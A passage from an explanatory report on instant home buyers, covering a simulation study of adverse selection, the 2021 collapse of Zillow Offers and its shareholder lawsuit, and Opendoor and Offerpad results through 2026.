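A lower offer raises the profit on each house but drives away owners of good houses first, so the remaining sellers are more likely to be hiding faults. The iBuyer then has to lower its offers again. This would continue until only faulty houses were left, but some owners of good houses like the convenience, and impatient owners will accept a low price to leave quickly. These owners correspond to the quarter in the worked example who accept any offer.

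After buying a house, the iBuyer repairs any faults and lists it, and the house stands empty until it sells. If upkeep suddenly becomes more expensive, the iBuyer cuts its price to sell sooner.

Buchak and colleagues took some inputs, such as how often Americans move, from outside sources. They calibrated 11 others, choosing values that made the simulated market resemble the real one in 2018, including the iBuyers' market share and the time houses took to sell. In this simulated market, iBuyers buy from 9.7% of impatient sellers and almost none of the patient ones.

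### What happens when conditions change

The researchers then changed one or two features at a time and recalculated the iBuyers' market share:

| Change | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None (2018 conditions) | 4.9% |
| Closing takes 90 days instead of 15 | About 0% |
| Closing takes 25 days, with equally accurate signals | Below 1% |
| Closing takes 15 days, but a quarter of signals are wrong | Below 2% |
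| Signals carry no information | Just above 1% |
| iBuyer rents out each house while it is for sale | About 14% |
| Listed houses sell in about 30 days | Close to 0% |
| Perfect technology | At most 20% |

Slower closing hurts the simulated iBuyer most. Taking ten more days to close removes most of its business, even if it values houses just as well, because its customers want to leave right away. This helps to explain why hardly anyone bought houses this way before. The simulated iBuyer has to be both fast and accurate, and a company with plenty of money but no software could have been only one or the other.

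As the iBuyer's signals go from perfect to useless, its discount on houses it judges good grows by only a little over 15%, but the share of owners of good houses who will sell to it falls by more than a third. Because margins are so thin, the business shrinks quickly. In a later summary for Columbia Business School, Piskorski, one of the four researchers, writes that iBuyers' market share collapses once the valuation error passes a point just above 5% of a home's value. Zillow's median error for unlisted homes is above that limit.

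In a slow market, a house takes longer to resell and costs more to hold, so an iBuyer has to offer less. The lower offers discourage owners of good houses from selling to it, which makes adverse selection worse even when the AVM is as accurate as before.

Very fast markets also hurt iBuyers. When listed houses sell in about 30 days, a 15-day closing saves an owner little time, and few owners of good houses will accept a discount for it. In this simulation, about 80% of the houses that an iBuyer judged good and bought turned out to need repairs.

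In the simulation, the iBuyer buys almost nothing in a hot market. A company that kept buying as many houses as before would have to raise its offers, and would attract mainly the owners whose houses it had overvalued. The real market was nearly as hot in 2021. That June, houses in 67% of US metropolitan areas typically found a buyer within 30 days, up from 5% of areas a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues think these conditions made Zillow's continued expansion unprofitable, though they wrote after its losses were known and decline to say why the company expanded.

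Perfect signals alone leave the iBuyers' share below 6%. The researchers give the 20% limit in the introduction to the July 2022 version of their paper, but they don't list what else they assumed to be perfect. Houses would still be slow to resell and would stand empty, which may limit how much better software can help the business. In a newer version, Buchak and colleagues extend the point by comparing houses with cars. They suggest that used-car dealers are common because cars are more alike, are easier to price and can be moved to wherever the buyers are.

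### How far to trust the numbers

The simulated market matches the real one closely on several targets, including the list price, the iBuyers' market share and the average time on the market. Others fit poorly:

| Target | Real market | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between patient and impatient sellers' list prices | 3.5% | 0.14% |
| iBuyers' resale premium | 0.5% | −0.01% |
| Share of iBuyers' houses needing repairs | 5.9% | 11.3% |
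| Share of iBuyers' houses with a price cut before sale | 56% | 65% |

The first miss matters most, because impatient sellers provide nearly all of the iBuyers' business. No data set records which sellers are impatient, so the researchers assumed that it was the half with the lowest asking prices, after adjusting for the features of each house. They got similar results when they assumed 25% or 15% instead, which is reassuring about the size of the group but doesn't test how impatient sellers behave.

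They also tested the model on the arrival of iBuyers, which they hadn't used to build it. When the iBuyers' share of a zip code rose by one percentage point, the prices of other houses there rose by about 1.4%, close to the roughly 1.6% the model implied. The model matched the speed of sales much less well. The chance of a listing selling within two weeks rose by 0.14% in the model and by 1.57% in the data.

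The 80% figure for hot markets is hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. In the calibration, 10.9% of houses have a hidden fault, and the iBuyer mistakes a faulty house for a good one only 0.3% of the time, so only about one in 2,700 of the houses it judges good is faulty. For 80% of the houses it buys from this group to be faulty, their owners would have to be more than 10,000 times as likely to accept as owners of good houses. The charts show a share of roughly half even in ordinary markets, which is just as hard to explain. It makes sense that the share rises in hot markets, since a seller with nothing to hide has less reason to accept a discount when listing is quick, but neither figure should be read as a measurement.

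Other conclusions have shifted between versions. In slides from November 2021, Buchak and colleagues described leaving houses empty as a minor cost. In the July 2022 paper, they call it a major drawback in the introduction, which their simulation with renters supports, but still treat it as unimportant in the conclusion. In that version, they estimate the cost of a hidden fault at $1,490, or about 0.6% of a typical house's price. Piskorski's limit of 5% is nearly nine times as large, so it probably comes from a later calibration.

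The simulations are most useful for showing the direction and relative importance of each force. The need for both speed and accuracy, for instance, doesn't depend on the exact size of any input. The market shares in the table are rough, and the 20% limit is the roughest because it describes a company very unlike any in the data.

The model doesn't include errors that affect many houses at once. In the model, each hidden fault belongs to one house, so the iBuyer's mistakes on different houses are unrelated, and it knows exactly how often it makes them. It can therefore lower its offers by the right amount in advance. But an iBuyer whose AVM has missed a turn in the market doesn't know that its offers are too high, and the first sign may be an unusually large number of acceptances. The model also assumes that the overall price level never changes, and it leaves out rival iBuyers that react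 to each other's offers.

The sales records can't fill that gap, because house prices were mostly stable or rising from 2013 to 2018. Buchak and colleagues say it is unclear whether iBuyers could survive a fall in prices. More owners might want a quick sale, but houses would be harder to price and slower to resell, and the companies would be financing them with borrowed money.

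## The collapse of Zillow Offers in 2021

Zillow ran its iBuyer business, Zillow Offers, from 2018 until it announced the closure in November 2021. The business failed after overpaying for thousands of homes within a few months, while American house prices were still rising. Company filings and a long shareholder lawsuit document the failure in unusual detail, though the company and its shareholders disagree about the cause.

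### From launch to closure

Until 2018 Zillow earned most of its money from advertising and from referring customers to real estate agents. It began buying homes in April 2018, four years after Opendoor. Richard Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and announced a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month, which the company hoped to reach by 2024. These details come from the shareholders' complaint, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022). The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the complaint was true.

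The pandemic froze the housing market for a time in 2020, and then prices rose sharply. *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (Carlson, 2021) notes that a national price index rose nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, the largest annual increase in its history. Zillow was behind its rivals and short of its purchase targets. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as an initial cash offer in some markets, and in June it upgraded the Zestimate to react faster to market trends.

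According to the shareholders, managers also started an effort called Project Ketchup, which raised offers to win more houses. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the change and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after it.

Zillow Offers collapsed within about two weeks. On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying homes for the rest of the year, and Zillow confirmed this the next day, blaming a backlog of renovations. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes what followed. On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow had listed many homes for less than it had paid. The next day Bloomberg reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes to investors. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

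Zillow (2021) published its third-quarter results the same day, and executives gave more detail on the earnings call. Michigan Public (2021) reported the numbers of homes and staff.

| Figures announced on 2 November 2021 | |
|---|---|
| Homes bought in the third quarter | 9,680 |
| Homes sold in the third quarter | 3,032 |
| Write-down on homes already owned | $304 million |
| Further losses expected in the fourth quarter | $240–265 million |
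| Other costs of closing the business | $175–230 million |
| Staff cuts | About 25% of more than 6,400 |

A write-down reduces the recorded value of something a company owns. Zillow compared what it had spent on its homes with what it expected to receive for them after selling costs, and recorded the shortfall as a loss. The fourth-quarter losses were mostly on homes that Zillow had agreed to buy but didn't yet own. It expected to complete those purchases and resell the homes for less than it paid.

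The homes division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, more than three times the $130 million that Zillow's advertising and referral business earned. The division lost $539 million over the first nine months of the year. Zillow expected it to lose another $348 million in the fourth quarter before interest, depreciation and share-based pay, which implied a loss of roughly $900 million for 2021.

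The homes' sale prices were still forecasts. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) put the price of the 7,000 homes at $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. Zillow expected to sell most of its remaining homes by the middle of 2022, and to lose between 5 and 7% on each home it sold in the fourth quarter of 2021, before interest. It expected the closure to bring in at least as much cash as it used, because selling the homes would recover money invested in them.

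### Three prices for one house

News of the closure made it easy to conclude that the Zestimate had failed. But Zillow Offers depended on three separate figures:

- the Zestimate, which estimates what a home is worth today;
- a forecast of what the home would sell for after Zillow had repaired and listed it;
- the offer, which is the amount Zillow chose to pay.

The shareholders described a process in which an owner who liked the Zestimate asked Zillow for an offer and a pricing expert adjusted the estimate. Computer models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow used the result to set its offer. The 2021 program that turned some Zestimates into initial offers removed the expert's adjustment.

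In simplified form:

forecast resale price = value today × (1 + monthly price growth)^months until resale

offer = forecast resale price − costs − target profit

Suppose a house is worth exactly $400,000 and Zillow expects to resell it in five months. Prices have been rising 1.5% a month, about the national average over the year to August 2021. Repairs, upkeep and selling costs come to $20,000 after the seller's fee, and Zillow aims only to break even.

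| | Growth stays at 1.5% a month | Growth slows to 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Offer | $410,900 | $410,900 |
| Resale price | $430,900 | $410,100 |
| Profit or loss after costs | $0 | −$20,800 |

In both cases, Zillow estimates today's value perfectly and prices never fall, but a slowdown in price growth costs it 5% of the resale price. An offer above the current value isn't necessarily a mistake, because a company that offered less in a rising market would buy few houses.

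Malik and Manzoor found that the Zestimate's largest errors shrank after the June 2021 upgrade, so the public estimate was improving in the same months that Zillow Offers was overpaying for homes. But its accuracy was measured against sales happening at about the same time, which is a much easier test than predicting prices several months ahead.

### An average loss too large to be bad luck

Zillow wanted its average profit or loss per home, before interest, to stay within 2% of breaking even. On the earnings call, Zillow (2021) reported an average profit of 5.76% for the second quarter and forecast a loss of 5 to 7% for the fourth.

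Unrelated errors on individual homes can't explain average losses that large. If Zillow's error on a single house had a spread of 11%, as its published accuracy for unlisted homes suggests, the average error over the 3,032 homes it sold in the third quarter would have a spread of 0.2%, or less than $800 a home. The expected fourth-quarter loss per home was at least 25 times that. Something must have pushed the prices Zillow paid in the same direction across most of its homes.

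The write-down is less reliable evidence of this. It works out at about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes Zillow sold. But write-downs count only losses, so if Zillow assessed its homes one at a time, gains on some didn't offset losses on others. Unrelated errors with an 11% spread would then have produced a write-down of more than 4%, even if offers were right on average. The 5 to 7% figure is an average over all the homes Zillow expected to sell, so it doesn't have this problem.

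### Price growth slowed

Zillow's main explanation was that it couldn't predict prices. It wrote in a shareholder letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that Zillow Offers needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker earns a small margin by buying and reselling quickly, without betting on where prices will go.

Allen Parker, the finance chief, said on the call that Zillow's forecasts didn't keep up with rising prices in the first half of 2021, so it paid less than it could have and made unusually large profits when it resold. In the second half, he said, prices were still rising but much more slowly, and Zillow had agreed to pay more for homes than it now expected to resell them for. When an analyst asked whether the trouble came from the forecasts or from unusual swings in actual prices, Zillow's short answer was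 the forecasts.

This explanation fits the timing and the evidence from Cook County, where the assessor's AVM valued neighborhoods too high after their rapid price growth slowed. A forecast of citywide price growth also affects the offer on every house in the city.

Forecast error does not explain the size of the swing as easily. The margin fell by between 10.8 and 12.8 percentage points from the second quarter to the fourth. If homes took five months to resell, the error in forecast monthly price growth would have had to change by more than 2 points, for example from 1.2 points too low in spring to 1.2 points too high in summer. Prices nationally were rising only about 1.5% a month. Errors of that size are possible in cities where prices were moving faster than average, but another cause may also have contributed.

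### Zillow raised its offers

The shareholders argued that Zillow had overpaid on purpose. They said managers running Project Ketchup added "overlays", fixed percentage increases on top of the price set by the algorithm and pricing analysts. From about the beginning of June to August 2021, these raised offers by an average of 4 to 8% across all of Zillow's markets. The later ruling puts the maximum at 7%, so the exact size is uncertain.

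The existence of the overlays is better established than their size or purpose. Zillow's lawyers accepted that the company hadn't relied solely on its algorithms and argued that there was no real difference between an overlay and a change to the pricing model. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, called them manual adjustments intended to make the algorithms more accurate. Shareholders saw them as a way to hit purchase targets.

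The overlays Zillow added to its offers could have both corrected forecasts that were too low and won more houses. Zillow was making 5.76% on each home when it wanted to be within 2% of breaking even, so it had room to pay more. If nothing else had changed, raising every offer by 4% would have cut the margin to about 1.8%, and raising it by 8% would have led to a loss of about 2.2%, which is almost exactly the company's target range.

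But price growth then slowed. The overlays leave 3 to 9 percentage points of the fall in margin unexplained. Price growth one percentage point a month below forecast for five months would account for about 5 of those points. This estimate is rough because the second-quarter margin came from homes Zillow had bought months earlier, and the size of the overlays is an allegation. Still, higher offers and slower growth together fit the reported figures better than either does alone.

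The June upgrade may have added to the problem. A model that reacts faster to rising prices and an overlay that compensates for a slow model both correct for the same delay, so Zillow could have corrected twice if it used both on the same homes. The court records don't show how much the upgrade changed Zillow's offers.

An overlay is also a direct source of shared error. A manager who adds 5% to every offer changes the price of every house the company buys, while an analyst who misjudges a kitchen gets only one house wrong. In this case the shared error came partly from how people chose to use the model, and a more accurate model might not have prevented it.

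Zillow's purchases more than doubled in one quarter after the change. At the time, the company credited better pricing models and strong customer demand. Its lawyers later argued that nothing showed it had persuaded anyone to sell who would not have sold anyway. That is a fair objection to the shareholders' claim about demand, but Zillow could still have overpaid by outbidding other buyers for houses already likely to be sold.

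### Nine in ten owners refused

Barton told investors that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow. With so many owners refusing, the company's purchases could have been heavily skewed toward homes it had overvalued, a form of adverse selection. This effect should also have been stronger in the fast market of mid-2021, when a quick cash sale was worth less to owners.

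If Zillow's errors had an 11% spread and, in the worst case, only the owners with the highest 10% of offers relative to true value had accepted, it would have overpaid by an average of 19%. Its second-quarter profit shows that the overpayment was not that extreme. Many owners evidently accepted or refused for other reasons, such as the date they had to move or the repairs they wanted to avoid.

Adverse selection can explain the swing from profit to loss only if it worsened, because some owners were always better informed than Zillow. The faster market could have worsened it, and so could a rise in all of Zillow's offers. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Zillow hasn't published the later sale prices of the homes it failed to buy.

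There is better evidence for a related effect, that Zillow bought far more homes after it raised its offers than before. By the shareholders' figures, it bought about 22,000 in the three quarters after the increase and about 3,600 in the two quarters before. Profits on the earlier homes could not have offset losses on so many later ones, even if the forecasting errors had averaged zero over the two periods.

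### Unfinished renovations

In October, Zillow blamed the pause on a shortage of workers and materials, and its results two weeks later confirmed a backlog. Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold in the third quarter. The division's revenue was $1.19 billion, compared with a forecast of about $1.45 billion. Zillow attributed the shortfall, around 700 homes at the average sale price, to limited capacity for renovations and resales.

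The shareholders blamed Zillow for part of the shortage. They alleged that Zillow had paid too much for houses and tried to save money by ordering smaller repairs and paying contractors less. Some contractors then turned down the work, they said, and unsold houses piled up. Zillow replied that it had told investors about the lower payments and its dependence on contractors. The judge noted that Zillow hadn't told investors that contractors were refusing jobs.

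A backlog makes each home more expensive to own, but the direct cost was small compared with the $304 million write-down. The homes division paid $15.7 million in interest in the third quarter, about a twentieth of that amount. Delay also doesn't reduce a house's value if prices are still rising, although it does cost money if the original offer assumed a quick sale at a higher price. Zillow attributed the write-down to paying more for homes than it expected to sell them for.

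The backlog probably did more damage by delaying the discovery that Zillow had overpaid. Zillow couldn't tell whether its summer offers had been too high until it tried to resell the houses, and by then it had signed contracts for thousands more. A company that bought and resold at the same pace would have seen its losses sooner and on fewer homes.

### Why Zillow closed the business instead of fixing it

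On the call, Barton said that Zillow could solve its operating problems, and its forecasting problems in most markets, but would still have to risk too much money. Barton believed the business needed to be many times larger to earn a steady profit, and had come to see it as more like a "leveraged housing trader", a company that borrows to bet on house prices.

In the third quarter Zillow bought about 3,200 homes a month, almost two-thirds of its monthly target for 2024. If the business had been ten times as large and made the same percentage error, the write-down would have been about $3 billion, nearly all of the $3.2 billion Zillow held in cash and investments. Buying more homes wouldn't have averaged out errors in its forecast of the market, so the risk would have grown in proportion to the business.

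Zillow's executives had an obvious interest in blaming an unpredictable market, since the alternative was to blame their own decision to pay more. Under either explanation, a large iBuyer can't afford a shared error of 5% or more from its model or its managers.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

Zillow's share price fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued two weeks after the announcement. They argued that, from August onward, Zillow had praised its pricing models and the strength of customer demand to investors without revealing the overlays. The lawsuit was not about whether Zillow's forecasts were reasonable.

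In December 2022 the judge let most of the shareholders' case against Zillow proceed. The two sides then argued largely over whether everyone who had bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 could sue as a group. The judge allowed this in August 2024, and a federal appeals court agreed in September 2025.

According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), Zillow argued to the Supreme Court that it had spoken only of "progress" on its pricing models, and that press and analyst reports had quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times before the collapse without moving its share price. Business groups and former regulators supported Zillow, arguing that a failed venture isn't evidence of fraud.

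The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). On 28 October Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the class action, without admitting wrongdoing. Insurance will cover about $48 million, and a judge still has to approve the settlement (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm representing the shareholders, believes it is the largest securities settlement in the history of the federal court in western Washington.

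If the judge approves the settlement, the trial due to start in September 2027 will not take place, and no jury will test the allegations about the overlays. Those allegations come from the complaint, which relies partly on unnamed former employees and press reports. The size of the settlement is weak evidence that they are true, because companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

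### One company's error and other companies' errors

Zillow Offers is strong evidence that one company's pricing errors can be shared across thousands of homes in many cities. Its average result was well above target in one quarter and well below it two quarters later, and unrelated errors on individual homes would not have produced either result. Treating both results as common errors, and assuming an 11% spread for each home, gives a correlation between homes of about 0.3, three times the 0.1 used in the earlier portfolio examples. However, two quarters are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the later result includes the effect of offers that Zillow deliberately raised.

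The case is much weaker evidence that different companies make the same errors. Every iBuyer faced the same slowdown in price growth, but the overlays, the pressure on contractors and the decision to catch up with rivals within a few months were Zillow's own. If the slowdown caused most of Zillow's losses, rivals that bought similar houses in the same cities that summer should have lost a similar percentage on each one, whereas they should have lost much less in the autumn of 2021 if Zillow's own decisions were the main cause.

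## Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin: did instant buyers lose money together?

Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow in the summer of 2021 but still made money, before interest and overheads, on the average home it sold that autumn. This suggests that Zillow's worst errors were specific to Zillow. A year later, Opendoor and Offerpad both lost money on the average home, and by almost the same percentage. This is harder to interpret, because two companies that own houses while prices fall will both lose money even if their valuations are unrelated.

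The table uses third-quarter results from Opendoor (2021), Opendoor (2022) and Offerpad (2022), and Opendoor's fourth-quarter results for 2021 and 2022. Opendoor's sales in late 2021, and its purchases and remaining homes in late 2022, are calculated from its other totals.

| Company and quarter | Bought | Sold | Held at end | Write-down | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opendoor, Q3 2021 | 15,181 | 5,988 | 17,164 | $31 million | $57 million |
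| Opendoor, Q4 2021 | 9,639 | 9,794 | 17,009 | — | $191 million |
| Opendoor, Q3 2022 | 8,380 | 8,520 | 16,873 | $573 million | $928 million |
| Opendoor, Q4 2022 | 3,427 | 7,512 | 12,788 | $73 million | $399 million |
| Offerpad, Q3 2021 | 2,753 | 1,673 | — | — | $15 million |
| Offerpad, Q3 2022 | 1,847 | 2,280 | — | $27.5 million | $80 million |

### Late 2021: one company's losses

In the quarter when Zillow wrote down its homes by $304 million, Opendoor wrote down a larger stock of homes by $31 million, or about 0.5% of the homes' value. The next quarter allows a better comparison, because both companies were then selling homes they had bought in the summer. Zillow expected to lose 5 to 7% on each home before interest, while Opendoor made 4.0%.

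Different prices for similar houses explain at least part of that gap. RealTrends (2021) reported an analysis by Mike DelPrete, who found that Zillow had wildly overpaid in Phoenix and Atlanta while Opendoor had paid market value. Both companies faced the same slowdown in those cities, so it can't account for the difference in what they paid. Opendoor bought 79% more homes in the third quarter than in the second and didn't cut its purchases until the fourth, when they fell by more than a third, so it didn't escape by being cautious early.

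Even so, Opendoor may have made the same error as Zillow and still turned a profit. Its average profit before interest, which it calls contribution margin, fell 6.8 percentage points, from 10.8% in the second quarter to 7.5% in the third and 4.0% in the fourth. Zillow's margin fell 3 to 9 points more than its raised offers can explain. The slowdown could therefore have reduced both companies' margins by about the same amount, with Opendoor staying profitable because it had started with nearly twice Zillow's margin.

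But some of Opendoor's drop was seasonal. Opendoor said in its 2026 results that its margin falls by an average of nearly 5 points between the second and third quarters, excluding 2023. That average includes the 2022 slump, but the 2021 fall of 3.3 points still looks ordinary. A company can plan for a seasonal dip, so it shouldn't count as a pricing error. Any pricing error the two companies shared in 2021 was therefore probably smaller than 6.8 points.

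### 2022: similar losses at two companies

Opendoor bought about 23,000 homes in the first half of 2022, almost twice as many as in the first half of 2021. Then higher mortgage rates drove buyers away. HUD, the US housing department, reported that sales of existing homes fell from an annual pace of 5.37 million in the second quarter to 4.77 million in the third. Opendoor owned about 17,000 homes at the start of the third quarter.

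Both companies report their average profit per home after interest, though Offerpad includes slightly more kinds of interest. The percentages below are that profit divided by revenue per home.

| | Q3 2021 | Q3 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opendoor | $26,600 (7.0%) | −$6,600 (−1.7%) | −8.7 points |
| Offerpad | $22,700 (7.0%) | −$4,500 (−1.2%) | −8.3 points |

The write-downs were much less alike, but they depend on how pessimistic each company's managers were. Opendoor's came to almost 9% of the value of its homes. According to The Real Deal's *Opendoor posts nearly $1B loss* (2022), the company assumed prices would keep falling and might fall faster. National Mortgage News' *Opendoor writes down home inventory by $573 million in slump* notes that the figure counted projected losses without offsetting them, presumably against gains on homes Opendoor expected to sell at a profit. Opendoor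 had also chosen to cut prices to sell sooner, which made its results worse than it had predicted.

Opendoor's shareholders absorbed the loss, with the book value of their equity falling from $2.25 billion to $1.49 billion in nine months. The company's homes and restricted cash still came to about $7.8 billion, against $7.1 billion of debt secured on its assets, so on paper the lenders remained covered.

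### Similar models or the same falling market?

Suppose a house is worth $400,000 in May and $368,000 in October. If two iBuyers with different AVMs both value it correctly in May, whichever one buys it loses $32,000 by October. If the buyer's AVM relied on old sales and valued the house at $408,000 in May, the company would lose another $8,000 by overpaying. Only that $8,000 comes from a valuation error and can be used to judge whether the companies' models were alike.

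The nearly matching results of Opendoor and Offerpad are weak evidence that they used similar models. Both companies prefer standardized houses in many of the same cities, and any two owners of such houses would have had similar results that autumn.

Homes bought later did better, which also fits the explanation that the falling market caused the earlier losses. Offerpad's finance chief reported that homes bought later in the year were already outperforming those bought before the downturn (Inman, *Offerpad posts net loss of $80M, ending profitability streak*, 2022). Opendoor expected homes it had bought since June to reach its target margins. If either company's AVM had consistently overvalued houses, the new purchases should have lost money too. But Opendoor had also lowered its offers relative to its estimates, so some of the improvement came from paying less.

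The companies could settle the question with records they already have. For each house they would need the AVM's estimate on the day of the offer, the offer itself, the forecast resale price and the actual one. They would also need a price index built afterward from sales agreed that same week, which gives a fairer picture of the market than anyone had at the time. The loss then splits as follows:

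- The estimate minus the value implied by the later index is the valuation error.
- The forecast change in price minus the actual change is the forecasting error.
- Anything left over comes from the house itself, its repairs or the company's chosen margin.

If Opendoor's and Offerpad's valuation errors rose and fell together across counties and months, their models, or the sales data behind them, were failing together. A comparison of these errors should include the offers owners refused, because owners accept high offers more often.

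An outsider could use public deeds to partly separate the effect of the falling market from that of bad pricing, by comparing iBuyers with ordinary buyers who bought similar houses in the spring of 2022 and resold them that autumn. If the ordinary buyers lost as much, the falling market explains the losses. Any extra iBuyer loss would suggest bad pricing. Buchak and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 2013 to 2018.

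Until somebody does the same for 2022, the falling market is the better explanation for most of the losses. Even if the companies valued houses correctly on the day of purchase, they could have lost money because they failed to foresee the fall, as millions of ordinary buyers did. A shared lag in the AVMs may well have added to the losses, since both companies depended on recent sales, but their published results can't show by how much.

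### Redfin closes RedfinNow

Redfin, a real estate brokerage and listings site, ran a smaller iBuyer business called RedfinNow. In November 2022, a week after Opendoor and Offerpad reported their losses, Redfin announced that it would close RedfinNow and cut 13% of its staff. Its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, told employees that the business required too much money and was too risky. Zillow had quit iBuying for much the same reason a year earlier.

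In July 2022 Zillow agreed to let people on its site request an offer from Opendoor. After the two closures and this agreement, fewer companies made cash offers, and more of the remaining offers depended on Opendoor's pricing. A flaw in that pricing would therefore affect a larger share of a much smaller industry.

### Opendoor speeds up again

Opendoor's business kept shrinking, and in 2025 the company narrowly avoided removal from the Nasdaq. Its new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, promised to buy and sell faster and more aggressively and to move away from an "asset manager" mindset (Meenan, 2025, *Opendoor Floats Plan to 'Rebuild' During Q3 Earnings Call*). In its *Q3 2025 Open House*, the company announced a plan called "Opendoor 2.0", which aims to make it profitable through software and AI.

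The figures for the latest quarter in the table come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), which summarized the results Opendoor filed on 5 November. The number of homes held at the end of that quarter follows from the purchases and sales.

| Quarter | Bought | Sold | Held at end | Listed over 120 days | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 3,139 | 51% | $90 million |
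| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 2,867 | 33% | $1,096 million |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 3,420 | 10% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 5,459 | 9% | $162 million |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 7,596 | 18% | $218 million |

Opendoor's large loss at the end of 2025 came mostly from a $933 million charge for retiring debt, not from houses. Revenue is also a poor guide to the new strategy. It fell 43.7% from a year earlier to $883 million in the second quarter of 2026, largely because Opendoor had bought few homes in late 2025 and so had fewer to sell.

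In Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026), Nejatian credited the improvement to "more accurate pricing", faster resale and careful selection of homes. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) ranked the homes bought in the fourth quarter of 2025 and in January 2026 among the company's best ever, excluding the pandemic years. Average profit before interest rose from 1.0% at the end of 2025 to 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

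That rise doesn't show that the AI pricing is more accurate, because lower offers and a spring market also raise the average profit. Better pricing of individual houses would narrow the spread of results, with fewer large gains and fewer large losses at the same average discount.

Opendoor has also reduced its exposure to falling prices through a program called Cash Now, More Later, in which it puts much less of its own money into each home. As the name suggests, the seller gets part of the price up front and the rest later. If the later payment depends on the resale price, a drop in the market costs Opendoor less and the seller more.

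### The autumn of 2026

In August 2026 Nejatian told investors that Opendoor's path to profit didn't depend on a housing recovery. Mortgage rates then rose from roughly 6.7% to 7.4% in two months, according to *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026). Opendoor had forecast that its third-quarter revenue would be at least 20% higher than a year earlier, but it rose 11.7%. Offerpad had forecast $90 to $100 million and took in $78.1 million. The rise in rates made both companies' August forecasts too high. These were forecasts of sales, not valuations of houses, but iBuyers need both, and a jump in rates can make both wrong at once.

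The two companies reacted differently. Offerpad demanded wider margins and backed out of some purchases already under contract, sometimes offering to list the house for the seller instead. It bought 605 homes and ended the quarter with 684. About 35% of its transactions now come from services that earn a fee without Offerpad owning the house, and it reported minimal write-downs.

Opendoor bought 78% more homes than it sold, and the share of its listings older than 120 days doubled. It wrote down its homes by $53 million, about 2% of their value, compared with almost 9% in the third quarter of 2022. It concedes that it is behind on its profit target and expects to earn less on fourth-quarter sales. Most of the homes it bought over the summer were still unsold at the end of September, and their resale prices will be the first real test of the new pricing in a weakening market.

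### Too small to move national prices

Zillow, Opendoor and Offerpad together bought about 27,600 homes in the third quarter of 2021, the busiest quarter covered here. HUD counted 6.12 million existing-home sales that year, or about 1.5 million a quarter. The table's 2026 figures are based on the assumption that existing homes are selling at about the 2025 pace, which the National Association of Realtors put at roughly 4.06 million a year.

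| Third quarter | Companies | Homes bought | Share of US sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Zillow, Opendoor, Offerpad | 27,614 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | Opendoor, Offerpad | 10,227 | 0.9% |
| 2026 | Opendoor, Offerpad | 5,470 | About 0.5% |

Even these shares overstate the companies' effect on prices, because an iBuyer soon puts the house back on the market. In the third quarter of 2021, the three companies bought about 16,900 more homes than they sold, or 1.1% of the quarter's sales. In late 2022, Opendoor sold about 4,100 more homes than it bought, or roughly 0.3% of a quarter's sales. Neither figure is large enough to have moved national prices much.

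If an iBuyer with 5% of sales in a single city stopped buying overnight, prices there could fall by about 7%, assuming that Buchak and colleagues' estimate of a 1.4% price rise per point of market share worked equally well in reverse. That is probably too high, since the estimate comes from years when iBuyers were expanding, and other buyers would step in as prices fell. But a company that stopped buying because it had overvalued homes would still own hundreds of houses in that city, and its withdrawal would lower the prices it could get for them.

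## How published estimates influence the prices they are trained on

Even in their busiest quarter, iBuyers bought less than 2% of the homes sold in the United States. But Zillow publishes estimates for most homes in the country, and these can move prices without Zillow buying anything, because sellers look at them before choosing an asking price and buyers look at them before making an offer. The resulting sale prices then go into the data for the next estimates. Whether this feedback loop matters for a whole market depends on whether errors in the estimates shrink or grow with each cycle.

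### One turn of the loop

Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate of its value, and the Zestimate is $420,000. The error can then spread in five steps:

1. The owner sees $420,000 and asks for more than she otherwise would.
2. Zillow revises the Zestimate when the asking price appears.
3. Buyers see the asking price with the revised Zestimate just below it, and make offers.
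4. The house sells, and Zillow revises the Zestimate again, toward the sale price.
5. The asking price and the sale price feed into the Zestimates of similar homes nearby, whose owners may be the next to sell.

The mortgage appraisal is a weak check on this process, since appraisers who know the contract price rarely value a house below it.

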